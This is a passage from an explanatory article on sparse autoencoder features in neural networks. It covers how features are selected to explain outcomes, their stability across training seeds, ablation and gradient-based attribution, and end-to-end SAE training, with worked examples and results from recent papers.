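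Researchers have used the same approach to analyse other kinds of data. Peng and colleagues describe a comparison of two versions of the OLMo2 language model, which used SAE features to find that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Another project looked for features of chatbot answers that predict which answer people prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic answers. A third used SAEs on protein models to find amino acid patterns that predict whether a protein stays stable when heated. In all three, the SAE helps researchers decide what to investigate, and they can then test their ideas with other evidence.

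The same five researchers wrote the HypotheSAEs paper and the argument for discovery, so the argument relies heavily on their own results. Their other main example is about how a language model plans a rhyme, which concerns the model's output rather than an outcome. They also accept that their distinction may be too sharp, since SAEs have begun to do better on some tasks with known concepts.

### Which part depends on the labels?

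HypotheSAEs conditions its list of hypotheses on the outcome, even though it learns its SAE dictionary without using the outcome. If we shuffled the clicks among the headlines, as in the earlier test, the SAE would stay the same, but the lasso would choose a different 20 features. HypotheSAEs therefore doesn't show that features can explain an outcome without being conditioned on it.

A paper may therefore be right that its dictionary of features was "learned without supervision" even though its explanation depends heavily on labels. The usual precautions for supervised learning apply to the selection step. In particular, researchers need to test the chosen features on data they didn't use to choose them, as HypotheSAEs does.

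### What can't selection recover?

Selection can't recover information that is missing from the code. Suppose two patients have exactly the same code, but one has a warning sign that the SAE failed to represent. The two patients will get the same predicted risk whichever features we select and however we weight them. More labels won't help, because they only affect how the regression uses the code. In the earlier example with an L1 penalty, a property of strength 0.2 never got a feature of its own, so there was no such feature to select.

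A missing feature is less serious if other features together carry the same information, as with the words that start with S. But an analyst who keeps only 20 features may not be able to include all of those.

Selection also has trouble with features that occur together. Suppose features A and B always fire on the same texts at the same strength, and the best total weight on them is 1. Putting all the weight on A, putting it all on B, or splitting it between them gives the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so the data don't determine which feature to select. If A and B are only nearly identical, chance variation in the sample may determine which one is kept. In hospital records, a drug and the illness it treats often occur together, and the lasso might keep the drug and drop the illness. The analyst could then report that the drug predicts death and that the illness doesn't matter.

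How strongly a feature fires can also affect the choice. If A fires four times as strongly as B on the same texts, the regression needs only a quarter of the weight on A, so the penalty is smaller. The lasso will keep A unless the analyst rescales the features first. Firing strength depends on the activations and the SAE's training, so this preference does not depend on which feature is the better explanation.

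Correlated features aren't always a problem. HypotheSAEs selected one feature representing being surprised or shocked and another representing unexpected actions or outcomes, and the descriptions of both were significant in the same regression. Each therefore predicted something about clicks that the other didn't. The lasso's list of predictors still shouldn't be treated as complete, because it leaves out anything that a selected feature already covers.

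### False discoveries

In a large dictionary, many features can appear predictive by chance. Suppose an analyst tests 10,000 features that have no relation to the outcome and accepts any with a p-value below 0.05. On average, 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 of them will pass. If the dictionary also has 100 features that do predict the outcome and the test catches 80 of them, the analyst will select about 580 features, and only about 14% of those will be predictive. Many of the other 500 may still have plausible descriptions.

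The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 features it would be 0.000005, which leaves an average of 0.05 false discoveries but also rejects many weak predictors. HypotheSAEs avoids most of this loss by selecting features on one set of texts and testing only the 20 descriptions on another, so its threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Even if all 20 hypotheses were wrong, we would expect only 0.05 of them to pass, so chance can't explain 15 successes on each dataset.

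A held-out test doesn't protect against an accidental pattern that is present in all the data. The SAE trained on speeches in Congress has a feature for North Dakota. If the state's members all belonged to one party, this feature would predict party in the held-out speeches as well. But we would learn little from it about how the parties differ in general, because it would only reflect who represented North Dakota.

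### Testing features against fake copies

Analysts can judge the features themselves with a method called Model-X knockoffs. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies it to SAE features. Without using the labels, the analyst generates a fake copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same relations to the other features. A truly predictive feature should predict the outcome better than its knockoff, while an irrelevant feature should do so only half the time.

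The copies have to be good enough that swapping any group of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution unchanged. The analyst then fits one regression to the features and the copies together. If feature i gets the weight $b_i$ and its copy gets $\tilde{b}_i$, its score is

$$W_i = |b_i| - |\tilde{b}_i|$$

Irrelevant features are equally likely to have positive and negative scores. The number of features with a score of −t or lower is therefore a good estimate of how many irrelevant features have a score of t or higher. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the analyst uses the smallest t for which

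$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : W_i \le -t\}}{\#\{i : W_i \ge t\}} \le q$$

and selects every feature with a score of at least t.

Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to predict whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation and set q to 0.1. With 4,096 labelled sentences, the method set a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 features. By the formula, at most 11 features could have scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.093 and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 0.1.

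The guarantee depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution, which gives continuous values on both sides of the average, whereas SAE features are never negative and are exactly zero when they don't fire. A copy is therefore often easy to tell apart from its original, so the swapping condition doesn't hold exactly. He describes the Gaussian as a stand-in, and how much it affects the error rate is an open question. The study also used a single random seed and reported accuracy (77.4%) only on the training sentences.

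The selection method Enkhbayar uses limits false discoveries among the features it selects, but doesn't similarly limit errors among those it rejects. A rejected feature may have a weak effect, or it may carry information that another feature already provides. So it doesn't follow that about 75% of the examined features carry no information about sentiment, as Enkhbayar concludes. He also suggests that features with strongly negative scores are misleading, but irrelevant features should have negative scores about half the time, so a few large negative values among 512 features are not surprising.

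Keeping only the most active features may have removed useful ones before the test began. The 512 features kept are 1.6% of the dictionary, and selecting by average activation favours features that fire often or strongly. The third-best feature in the study fired on only 5.2% of the inputs, so a fairly rare feature can still be a strong predictor.

The formula's numerator is at least 1, so with q = 0.1 the method selects either at least ten features or none. If only five features in the dictionary predict the outcome, it will usually select none. An analyst who wants a short explanation may do better with a held-out test.

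### Would another SAE give the same features?

Even a feature that passes these tests may depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

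On Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, SAEs with about 32,000 features shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in one were missing from all eight others. SAEs with wider dictionaries or more active features overlapped less, and SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

A feature can have a clear description and still not appear in another SAE. One of the unshared features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest match in the other SAE seemed to respond to short pieces of longer words.

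These figures cover whole dictionaries, so we can't directly infer from them how many of 20 selected features would reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give some reason to expect selected features to reappear at a higher rate. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in 5% or fewer. The overlap is higher than in the earlier study partly because they used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions.

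Removing the stable features hurt the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable features firing less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. But predicting the next token is different from predicting an outcome. A rare symptom might matter a great deal for a few patients while barely affecting the average next-token loss, and rare features tend to be unstable.

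Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs lie in much the same part of activation space. They reproduced this in a synthetic test with 32 dimensions, where 80 properties had directions spread over the whole space and 20 shared one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because there are many ways to divide a plane among a few directions. In a case like this, features from two SAEs could predict an outcome equally well, yet the analyst would have different features to name.

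More training data helps, but it may not solve the problem. In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction and the accuracy of single-feature probes were already close to the reference. An analyst could therefore get the expected accuracy from a feature that a longer training run wouldn't produce.

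HypotheSAEs trains on far less data than this (8,800 pairs of headlines) and has a much smaller dictionary, so we can't apply these percentages to it. The hospital SAEs are closer to a prediction task, and only 21% of their middle-layer features had a close match in other runs.

How much this matters depends on what the analyst does with the features. If a feature suggests that surprise increases clicks, anyone can test the idea without the SAE, and it may be true even if another seed might not have suggested it. An explanation such as "this patient's risk is high because feature 812 is active" can't be tested without the SAE. The analyst should at least train several SAEs and check whether the same concept turns up each time. The analyst can also combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often, and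 trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

### Selecting features by meaning

All the methods so far keep a feature because it predicts the outcome in the data, so they will also keep shortcuts. If every record of a fatal case came from one hospital, they would readily select a feature for that hospital's name. *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead selects features by their meaning.

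They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on activations from Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned the SAE on text from the task. GPT-4o-mini summarised the texts that activated each feature most and rated how relevant the feature was to the task. A feature counted as unintended if it had a clear meaning but GPT-4o-mini didn't rate it as definitely relevant. When the task was detecting harmful requests, for example, a feature for planning a robbery was relevant, while a feature for the word "According" was unintended.

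The classifier is a logistic regression on the original activations, with weights w. The researchers first subtract the unintended features from each activation. They then train the classifier with an extra penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{prediction loss} + \beta \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unintended}} |w \cdot d_i|$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature i, and β sets the penalty's strength. We saw earlier that $w \cdot d_i$ is the weight a dense probe gives to feature i, so the penalty makes the classifier rely less on the unintended directions. Because the classifier works on activations rather than the SAE's code, it can still use information that the SAE does not represent.

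Subtracting the features isn't enough on its own because other features may carry the same information. Removing gender from a job application doesn't help much if the name is still Alice. In the experiments, subtraction without the penalty gave an F1 score of 40.8 on harmful requests, about the same as the 41.0 of an ordinary classifier. With the penalty, the score was 50.4.

The best of the other regularisation methods scored 44.8 on that task. The gain over the best alternative was smaller for predicting which chatbot answer people prefer (72.4 compared with 71.5). On the third task, telling pneumonia from upper respiratory infections in conversations between patients and doctors, the scores were 68.2 and 65.2. That result is weak evidence because the standard deviation over six seeds was 6.1 points, about twice the gain.

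The result for harmful requests is more convincing, partly because the training and test data came from different sources. A classifier that relied on patterns specific to the training data would be likely to do badly on the test data. But any penalty on the weights can reduce overfitting, whatever the penalised features mean. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the improvement comes from the language model's judgements.

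Selecting features by meaning also requires someone to know in advance what should count as relevant. That is reasonable for harmful requests, but it could defeat the purpose when studying what makes people click on a headline. A language model might reject an unexpected predictor because it seems unrelated to clicks.

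## Does a feature that predicts the outcome explain the model's prediction?

Post-hoc selection finds features that predict the outcome, but the network may not use those features to make its own prediction. Suppose a hospital model gives a patient a high risk of death, and an analyst explains this by pointing to a feature for high troponin. The analyst could mean any of three things:

1. The feature is active on this patient's record.
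2. Across many patients, the feature tends to be active when patients die, or when the model predicts that they will.
3. The model's prediction for this patient depends on the feature, so changing the feature's value would change the predicted risk.

Only dependence explains the prediction. A feature can be active, and can correlate almost perfectly with deaths, in a model that ignores it.

Correlating features with the model's predictions instead of the true outcomes gives better evidence about the model, but it still doesn't show that the model relies on those features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by a classifier's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them. In the paper's example, the classifier sorts news articles into four topics, and a user can look up which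 features are associated with science articles that it mistakes for business. One feature fires on sports statistics, and the classifier nearly always labels those articles as sports. But an article full of scores probably also names teams and players, and the classifier may rely on those names instead.

### Splitting an output exactly

Dependence is easiest to measure when the network computes its output as a weighted sum of the activation, w · x + b. Write e for the reconstruction error, x − x̂. The output then splits into the same kinds of terms as the dense probe's score did earlier:

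$$w \cdot x + b = (b + w \cdot c) + \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

Here w comes from the network, not from a probe that an analyst fitted, so the terms describe how the network computes its output. Each feature contributes its activation multiplied by w · d, the network's weight on that feature's direction. Ordinary SAE training never uses w, so it does not push the features with the largest weights to have the strongest activations.

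Suppose the bias term b + w · c is zero and two features are active:

| Term | Activation (z) | Network's weight (w · d) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | −1.2 |
| Network output | | | 0.9 |

Feature 1 is 20 times as active as feature 2 but contributes only a twentieth as much to the output. An analyst who explains the output by naming the most active feature would pick the one that contributes least. The features' contributions also add up to 2.1, more than twice the actual output, so a list of features would be misleading without the error term.

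The error can have this effect even when it is small. If w has length 4, an error of length 0.3 pointing directly against w contributes −1.2. The squared length is about 100 for the activation in this example and 0.09 for the error, so the SAE has reconstructed the activation with a squared error of less than 0.1%.

Correlation can also greatly overstate feature 1's effect. Suppose the two features always fire together, with feature 1 always 20 times as strong, and the error is zero. The output is then 0.21 times the activation of feature 1, so a regression on feature 1 alone would predict it perfectly, with a slope 21 times the network's real weight. Based on that slope, we would expect removing feature 1 from our example to lower the output by 2.1, when it would actually lower it by only 0.1.

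The contributions in the table are relative to an activation of zero, which isn't always the baseline an analyst wants. If feature 2 has an activation of 0.5 on every input, it adds 2.0 to every output and can't explain why one patient's risk is higher than another's. To explain how a patient differs from the average patient, we'd subtract each feature's average activation from its activation for that patient.

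### Deeper networks

Researchers often train SAEs on a middle layer, and the layers after it are not a weighted sum. They include attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps, so no single w describes them. If the output changes smoothly, we can still use its gradient at the current activation, written g(x), which gives the output's rate of change in each direction. Removing feature i changes the output by roughly

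$$-z_i\,\big(g(x) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This is only a local version of the split. The gradient depends on x, so the same feature can raise the output on one input and lower it on another. The approximation is good for small changes, but setting a strong feature to zero may be a large change. The contributions also no longer have to add up to the output.

Suppose the later layers output the smaller of 1 and z₁ + z₂, and both features have an activation of 1. The output is then 1. A small change to either feature leaves the output at 1, so both local contributions are zero. Removing either feature completely also leaves the output at 1. But removing both lowers it to 0, so the output depends on the two features together.

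### Most active and most influential

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the local split to rank features. Its method, GradSAE, multiplies each feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, then averages the product over the input's tokens. GradSAE scores every feature in one backward pass, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.

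They tested GradSAE on questions about short passages, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 features. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly. For each question, they zeroed either the most active features or the features with the highest GradSAE scores. The table shows how many answers were still exactly right.

| Features set to zero | Most active | Most influential |
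|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

About 103 features were active per input, and 51 is roughly half of them. When the researchers instead removed the same number of features with the lowest positive scores, 98.2% of the answers stayed exactly right. Many active features therefore have little influence on the answer, though this test wouldn't detect changes in the model's confidence that were too small to change the answer.

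Only 18% of the features in the most active half were also in the most influential half. We don't know whether that is less than chance. Two random halves of one set would share about 50% of their features, but the researchers counted the 103 features at the last token and ranked features across all tokens, so they were probably choosing from a much larger set.

Two questions about the same passage shared 90% of their most active features but only 50% of their most influential ones. The most active features mostly reflect the passage, so an explanation based on them would look much the same whichever question the model was answering.

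The comparison somewhat favours GradSAE, because it selects only features that push towards the model's answer. The most active features can include some that push against it, and removing those would help preserve the answer. The comparison also had no random sets of features as a baseline. Still, the difference was larger in later layers. At layer 31, 69.5% of the answers stayed the same after the most active half was removed, compared with 6.5% after the most influential half was removed.

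Shu and colleagues also tried to change the answer by replacing a question's influential features with those from another question about the same passage. At best, the model gave the other question's exact answer 8% of the time. So even if removing certain features ruins an answer, those features may be far from enough to produce one.

### Why a correlation doesn't give the size of an effect

Even with unlimited examples, we may not be able to tell from correlations how changing a feature would change the output. Suppose every activation we observe has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3), and the output always equals their common value. The network might return the first coordinate, the second, or five times the first minus four times the second. All three networks fit every observation, but raising only the first coordinate by 1 would raise the output by 1, 0 or 5, respectively.

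Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. They consider any score computable from activations and outputs on ordinary inputs, including correlations, differences between class averages and probe weights. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction in which the observed activations don't vary, the scores are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

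The proof allows for a very wide range of possible networks, and it applies most strongly to small samples. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so their activations could differ in at most ten independent directions out of hundreds or thousands. More prompts would cover more directions, but someone who has the network can compute the gradient directly instead of inferring the network's response from observations.

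Guo and colleagues compare two predictions of what an intervention will do. The first comes from a linear regression of the output on a feature. The second is the local effect, which they get by averaging the gradient's prediction over prompts. They show that the gap between the two splits exactly into three terms:

- **Curvature.** The regression fits one slope across all the prompts, which may differ from the network's average sensitivity to small changes.
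- **Omitted variables.** The regression credits a feature with the effects of whatever changes along with it, as in our example with the slope of 0.21.
- **Covariance between the change and the sensitivity.** An ablation changes only the inputs on which the feature fires, and the network may be unusually sensitive on those inputs.

The covariance between a feature's activation and the output's slope is easy to overlook. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on 10% of prompts, and the output's slope with respect to it is 2 on those prompts and 0 on the rest. Removing the feature lowers the average output by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Multiplying the average change (0.1) by the average slope (0.2) leaves out the covariance and gives only 0.02.

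The researchers measured the gap on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using eleven tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features with FDFI, a statistical importance method that accounts for correlations among features. For these features, the local effect was typically 2.8–4.6% of the regression slope, so the slope overstated the effect by a factor of roughly 20 to 35.

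They then intervened on the network to see which prediction was right. For small steps along a feature's direction, the gradient's prediction was almost exact. It was still closer than the regression's for nearly all features when the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features.

When the researchers set single features to zero, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of the cases where the output changed, compared with 17–35% for the regression. The regression scored worse than guessing partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong. The researchers fitted it to the last token only, where many of the selected features never fire, so it predicted no change for those features.

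The choice of prediction also affects which features an analyst would pick. The researchers pushed the activation along the direction of each feature that FDFI had selected and identified the feature with the largest effect. The gradient ranked that feature first in 16 of 28 cases, FDFI in 3 and the regression slope in 1. The gradient's advantage over FDFI was less consistent for whole sets of features. Removing the gradient's set had a larger average effect in three models, but removing FDFI's set had the larger effect in Gemma-2-2B.

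In these experiments, even a correlation with the network's own output was a poor guide to what the network uses. A correlation with an external outcome, such as clicks or deaths, is less direct evidence of what it uses.

### A neutrino model with two outputs

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) distinguish association from dependence in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. Their network, PolarBERT, analyses pulses of light recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. It summarises each event in 256 numbers, and its final component, the direction head, uses only this summary to predict where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the summaries, without labels.

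They divided a million simulated events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstructions, finding candidate features, confirming them and intervening on them. A feature had to pass three tests:

1. Association: the feature separates events with a property from events without it, with an AUC of at least 0.75, and the researchers check the result on new events.
2. Selectivity: the feature still separates them after the researchers match the events on other variables, such as total light and the neutrino's true direction.
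3. Causal relevance: removing the feature changes the output by more than a fixed minimum, and by at least two standard deviations more than the average of 20 control removals. The controls are features that fire about as often. The effect must also be specific to events with the property.

The selectivity test removed some candidate features whose top examples were misleading. One example involves "clean" events, which have few of the pulses most likely to be noise. In the strictest matched comparison, one feature had an AUC of 0.51 for clean events, close to chance, even though they were 15 times as common among the events that activated it most strongly as in the whole sample.

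Another feature, for bright and clean events, did much better, with an AUC of 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching. Yet removing it raised the direction head's error by only 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls. Replacing the whole summary with its average changed the predicted direction by about 56°. Removing 194 features that became less active as events became noisier also made almost no difference. The SAE's reconstruction shifted the direction by only 0.65° on average, so information lost in the reconstruction doesn't explain these results.

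The researchers then trained a second component, an uncertainty head, on the same summaries to predict how wrong the direction head would be. The uncertainty head did depend on the bright-clean feature. Removing the feature would raise a 10° predicted error to about 14°, and the effect was well above that of the controls. The result held for all four SAEs they trained from different random starting points, although the size of the effect varied about threefold.

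Both tests used the same activation, dictionary and feature, and only the component using them differed. We therefore can't say whether a feature explains "the model's prediction" until we specify which prediction. In a hospital model, a feature might matter for predicted length of stay but not for predicted risk of death.

The negative result for the direction head applies only to the last step of the computation. Earlier layers may have used brightness to compute the direction before writing the direction into the summary, and an intervention on the final summary can't detect that.

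### Classifiers built on the features

An analyst can avoid many of these problems by building a new classifier whose only inputs are SAE features. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) do this in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, aiming for a detector of AI-written text whose decisions a teacher or editor can inspect.

They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B to detect AI text and trained SAEs on four of its layers. A language model described each feature, and a second check scored how well the description predicted the feature's activations. They kept the features whose descriptions scored above 0.7 and fitted a logistic regression to each feature's highest activation in each text.

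Before it is converted to a probability, this classifier's score is exactly a constant plus the sum of each feature's value times its weight. The sum has no reconstruction error term because the classifier never uses the original activation. If a feature contributes 2.0 to the score, it explains that much of the classifier's decision.

It doesn't follow that the feature explains the neural detector's decision. The researchers also fitted a regression to features of the ordinary Gemma-2-2B, which was not fine-tuned to detect AI text. The table gives the AUC on text from the same source as the training data and on one of the test sets from other sources.

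| Detector | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 0.998 | 0.856 |
| Regression on the neural detector's features | 0.992 | 0.824 |
| Regression on the ordinary model's features | 0.969 | 0.953 |

The regression on the ordinary model's features is much better than the neural detector on unfamiliar text, so it must rank many of those texts differently. The regression on the neural detector's own features has a similar AUC to the detector, but this doesn't show that the two agree on individual texts or that their predictions have the same basis. Two detectors can each rank a different 15% of pairs wrongly.

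A university that uses the regression to flag essays can give a student the real reasons for the flag, but if it uses the neural detector and gives the regression's reasons, it is using one model to explain another model's decision.

Even exact contributions are only as useful as the feature descriptions, and a description can be too broad and still score well. When Dugan and colleagues informally checked some of their features, about half of the descriptions were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

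To test the descriptions on real text, they had a language model rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time, then compared the change in the classifier's score with the feature's calculated contribution. For features that passed the 0.7 threshold, the rank correlation was about 0.8 on academic peer reviews and 0.41–0.62 on general text. The rewrites also changed other features, by 11–43% as much as the intended one.

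The explanations can also reveal that a classifier relies on something trivial. One of the strongest signs of a review by GPT-4o was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 54,293 AI reviews and 11 human ones. This correctly explains why the classifier flags a review, but it may be useless for detecting reviews written by a different AI model or reviews from which someone has deleted the colons.

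### Limits of ablation

Ablation tests dependence more directly than correlation does, but it can miss a real dependence or suggest a false one. For example, when either of two features is enough to produce the output, removing only one has no effect. Features with overlapping information are common in SAEs, so researchers need to remove groups of features as well as single ones. Absorption makes these groups harder to find, because a feature's description may not mention all the information it carries.

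Ablation can also produce large effects for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation is (8, 0), and the SAE rebuilds it from the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 5. The two features contribute (4, 3) and (4, −3), so their second coordinates cancel. Removing the first feature leaves (4, −3), which changes the second coordinate from 0 to −3. The network may never produce a value near −3 there on real inputs.

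If the output is the second coordinate, removing this feature changes it from 0 to −3. Even the exact split gives the two features contributions of 3 and −3. A dictionary with a single feature in the direction (1, 0) would reconstruct the same activation and give that feature a contribution of zero. The exact split therefore depends on the dictionary, and another SAE can divide the same output differently.

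*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports evidence of this cancellation in language models where one direction accounts for most of the variance. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. Many of the top features jointly reconstruct the dominant direction, and each SAE splits that reconstruction among its features differently. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature that lies outside the dominant direction did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature, which is consistent with ablation breaking a cancellation between features.

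A feature in the neutrino SAE has a similar problem. Its average activation rises with an event's brightness, and setting it to zero raises the direction error by 11–15° on clean events. But it barely distinguishes individual bright events from dim ones (an AUC of 0.53), and raising it above its normal value also makes the prediction worse. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the direction head works properly only when this feature is near its normal value, and that the head doesn't use it as a measure of brightness. Someone who saw only the ablation result and the average trend might have reported that the model uses brightness to find the direction.

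Replacing a feature with its average value, or with its value from another real input, can keep the activation closer to normal than setting the feature to zero. The activation may still be unrealistic, because the other features stay the same. For example, a record could combine one patient's troponin level with another's diagnosis.

Random controls help separate a feature's own effect from general damage. In the neutrino study, the random sets matched to the 194 features typically raised the direction error by more than 7°, because some sets included features that the reconstruction depended on. Without controls, a researcher could have mistaken such damage for evidence about a concept. The spread of the controls also matters. In the earlier hospital experiment on warfarin, the chosen features had more effect than the average random set, but their effect was still within the range of the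 random sets.

Even if removing a set of components hurts a task more than removing a random set, those components may not be specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the parts of language models responsible for each of six tasks. They worked mainly with attention heads, feed-forward blocks and single neurons, so their numbers may not carry over to SAE features. For most tasks, removing the task's heads and blocks hurt accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size and type. But removing the parts found for other tasks hurt almost as much. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the parts and 5.4 with another, mainly because the sets shared many feed-forward blocks.

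Sets of single neurons were more specific, but they varied greatly between examples. Neurons that appeared in the sets for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's set. An explanation of one prediction might therefore be of little use for explaining the next, even within the same task.

An analyst could run the same check on a hospital model. If removing the troponin feature lowers the predicted risk of death, the analyst could also remove the features that matter most for predicted length of stay. If the predicted risk of death falls as much, the first result is weak evidence that troponin has a special role in predicting death.

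## What changes when the network's own output enters the training loss?

Ablation measures how much the output depends on a feature, but only after the SAE has learned its dictionary. If the dictionary has no feature for something the network relies on, ablation can't reveal it. Researchers can instead include the network's output in the SAE's training loss, which then penalizes the SAE for losing information the output depends on.

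### What an output error rewards

The effect is easiest to see when the network's output is a weighted sum of the activation, w · x + b. If the SAE reconstructs x as x + e, where e is the error, using the reconstruction changes the output by w · e. Standard training penalises ‖e‖², regardless of the error's direction. A loss on the output would penalise (w · e)², which is zero when e is at right angles to w.

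Take a property that occurs in a fraction p of inputs, at strength m along a direction d, and ignore the sparsity penalty and the constants. If the SAE leaves out only this property, the average cost is

$$p\,m^2 \;\text{ under reconstruction error}, \qquad p\,m^2\,(w \cdot d)^2 \;\text{ under output error}$$

In our earlier example, formatting was present in 30% of inputs at strength 4 and the outcome property in 1% at strength 1. Leaving out formatting adds 4.8 to the reconstruction error, while leaving out the outcome property adds 0.01. Suppose the network's output does not depend on formatting and gives the outcome property a weight of 3. Leaving out formatting then adds nothing to the output error, while leaving out the outcome property adds 0.09. An SAE with room for one feature would therefore represent the outcome property instead of formatting if it were trained on output error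 rather than reconstruction error.

### End-to-end training

A language model has many layers after the SAE, so no single w describes them. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore measured the change in output directly, by running those layers during training:

1. Run the language model on a text and record its probabilities for the next token, y.
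2. Run it again, but at the chosen layer replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.
3. Run the remaining layers on the reconstruction to get new probabilities, ŷ.
4. Adjust the SAE's weights to bring ŷ closer to y, keeping the language model's own weights frozen.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1, \qquad \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) = \sum_t \hat{y}_t \log \frac{\hat{y}_t}{y_t}$$

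where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero only when they are identical. If the network originally gives one token 90% and another 10%, and the reconstruction swaps them, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76. Nothing in this loss compares the reconstruction with the activation itself.

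That freedom carries a risk. The reconstruction might produce the right output by a route through the later layers that the original network doesn't use, and its features would then describe the wrong computation. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a variant that also matches the activations at later layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi\,\|z\|_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \|\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

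Here l is the SAE's layer, L is the number of layers, and β sets the weight of the new term. The sum starts after the SAE's layer, so the SAE can still drop parts of the activation that later layers ignore. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that matching later activations may bring back some features that matter less to the output.

### How many features does each SAE need?

The table compares three SAEs trained at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, each with 46,080 initial features. All three raise the model's next-token loss by similar amounts. The loss is 3.139 without an SAE.

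| Training | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active features, both end-to-end methods raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the standard SAE did not noticeably improve with a larger dictionary or twice as much data.

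The plain end-to-end SAE achieved this with worse reconstructions. Apart from the first token of each text, its reconstructions were on average 31% as long as the original activations, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. GPT-2 rescales activations before its layers use them, so a reconstruction can be far too short and still give nearly the right output. The activations in later layers were also far from the originals. In the last few layers, the variant brought them about as close to the originals as standard training did.

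Plain end-to-end training also gave quite different features from different random seeds, which suggests that many dictionaries can produce the same output. The variant's features were much more consistent across seeds. This is a good reason to prefer the variant for naming the features behind a prediction, even though it needs a few more active features.

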